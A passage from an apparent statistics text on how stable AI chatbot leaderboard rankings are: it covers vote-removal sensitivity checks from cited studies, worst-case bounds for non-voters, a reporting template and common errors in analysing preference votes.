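Rankings also need a stability check, because a few votes can decide which model comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, search for a small set of votes whose removal would change the top model, or the membership of a larger group such as the top five. Trying every set is impractical. The 57,477 votes in their Chatbot Arena dataset form about 1.65 billion pairs, and each pair would require refitting the Bradley–Terry model. They use an approximation instead:

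1. Fit the model to all the votes. Choose one model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the closest scores.
2. Estimate how removing each vote would change the gap between the two models' scores.
3. Select the votes whose removal would shrink the gap most, assuming that their effects add up.
4. Remove those votes and refit the model to check whether the order really changes.

In step 2, removing a vote changes the scores by approximately

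−H⁻¹x(y − p).

Here y is 1 if the first model won and 0 if it lost, and p is its predicted probability of winning. The vector x has a 1 for the first model, a −1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The matrix H measures how much information the votes contain about the scores. Upsets have a large influence because y is far from p.

The refit ensures that every reported change is real. But the search can miss a fragile ranking, because several votes may have a large effect together even if none does individually.

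In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the approach to reversing votes, adding votes and removing whole models. They tested seven datasets, including two from sport. The table shows how many changes were enough to replace the top model or team.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
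|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | not tested | not tested |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |
| MT-Bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
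| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

These counts are upper limits, since a smaller set might also work. For WebDev Arena, Huang and colleagues confirmed by refitting that removing 18 votes was enough. The other search, which gave 179, therefore probably missed a smaller set, unless differences in data processing explain the gap.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more stable because it uses expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because MT-Bench is also fairly stable with an AI judge. Another possible reason is that it has only six models, whose scores may be further apart.

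The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both versions of GPT-4, and two votes decided which ranked first. In both votes, the same version lost to a much weaker model. GPT-5.1 rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times, but that doesn't make the votes invalid. Deleting votes because they conflict with an AI judge's ratings would introduce a new bias. It would be better to report the two models as nearly tied.

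Rankings are harder to change when sampling error is taken into account, but a few changes to the data are sometimes still enough. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also looked for changes that would put a lower-ranked model above its neighbour with no overlap between their confidence intervals. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as reversing their order alone. On Chatbot Arena, removing 19 votes was enough to put the 23rd-ranked model above the 22nd without overlap.

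### What the stability check measures

With only two models, the check measures the margin of victory as a share of the votes. Suppose a model wins 50.5% of 100,000 votes. Its 95% confidence interval is 50.2% to 50.8%, which excludes a tie, but removing 1,001 of its wins, about 1% of the votes, would reverse the result. A model that wins 51% of 1,000 votes has an interval of 48% to 54%, which includes a tie, but reversing its lead would require removing 21 of its wins, or 2.1% of the votes. The second lead is more stable by this measure but less certain statistically.

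If a ranking fails the check, a few unusual or malicious votes could decide the winner, but it doesn't follow that a new batch of votes would probably change the ranking. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of votes at random, Chatbot Arena's top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed in any other dataset.

Passing this check doesn't show whether confounding or missing votes have biased the result. In the earlier example where 93% of users were silent, B won 400 of the 700 votes. Reversing that result would require removing 101 votes, or 14%, so it would look more stable than any ranking in the table. But 60% of all users preferred A. A hidden confounder can also shift thousands of votes slightly, so that no small group of votes is responsible for the result.

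### A reporting template

A report should state the estimand, a single estimate with its main assumption, the bounds that hold without that assumption, and the breakdown value. It should also give the sampling uncertainty and a plausible range, fixed in advance, for the sensitivity parameter. The table shows these for the main example, before and after a follow-up that 300 of 400 people answer.

| Item | Votes only | With the follow-up |
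|---|---|---|
| Estimand | A's win rate against B across all such comparisons on the site, with or without a vote | The same |
| Single estimate and its assumption | 53.0%, if voters and non-voters have the same tastes within each topic | 52.2%, if people who ignored the follow-up resemble those who answered |
| Worst-case bounds | 34.2% to 74.2% | 47.7% to 57.7% |
| Breakdown value | A loses its majority if fewer than 39.5% of non-voters prefer it | A loses its majority if fewer than 23% of people who ignored the follow-up prefer it |
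| Plausible range, fixed in advance | 40% to 60% of non-voters prefer A | A's support among people who ignored the follow-up is within 15 points of its support among those who answered |
| Resulting win rate | 50.2% to 58.2% | 50.7% to 53.7% |
| Win rate with sampling uncertainty | 49.6% to 58.8% | 48.7% to 55.7% |

The figures in the follow-up column also depend on outcome stability. Neither column shows that most users prefer A. If the report gave only the single estimate from votes, with its 95% interval of 51.7% to 54.3%, it would seem to show that most users prefer A.

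The template also helps plan the next round of data collection. Following up all 4,000 non-voters wouldn't settle the question if a quarter of them still didn't answer, because the lower limit would be 49.8%. If the developer instead followed up 1,000 people and 90% answered, with the same 45% preferring A, the lower limit would be 50.3%.

### Common errors

An analyst who chooses the plausible range after seeing the result may stop just short of the breakdown value. The example's range of 40% to 60% should make readers suspect this, because A loses its majority at 39.5%. Starting the range at 35% would lower the smallest possible win rate to 48.2%. A plan dated before the votes arrived or a calibration against other data would help to reduce that suspicion.

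Another error is to read bounds as a confidence interval. A report that makes this error might attach a 95% probability to the bounds themselves, treat the midpoint as the best estimate, or claim that more votes will narrow the range. The midpoint of 34.2% and 74.2% is 54.2%, but the votes give no reason to think that value is more likely than 40%.

Reports can also allow for one failure while ignoring another. Suppose the page always showed A first, which could have shifted its share among voters by up to 3 points in either direction. If non-voters have the same tastes as voters, A's win rate is between 54% and 60%. If display order had no effect and 40% to 60% of non-voters prefer A, it is between 50.2% and 58.2%. A keeps its majority in both analyses, but if both problems are possible at once, the range is 48.4% to 60.0%. A report that varies only one parameter should state which other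 assumptions it holds fixed.

When estimators share an assumption, their agreement is not evidence for it. In the example with 93% of users silent, weighting by topic, imputation by topic and the doubly robust estimator would all give A a win rate of 44%, although the true rate is 60%. All three assume that votes are missing at random within topics, an assumption that only data on the silent users could test.
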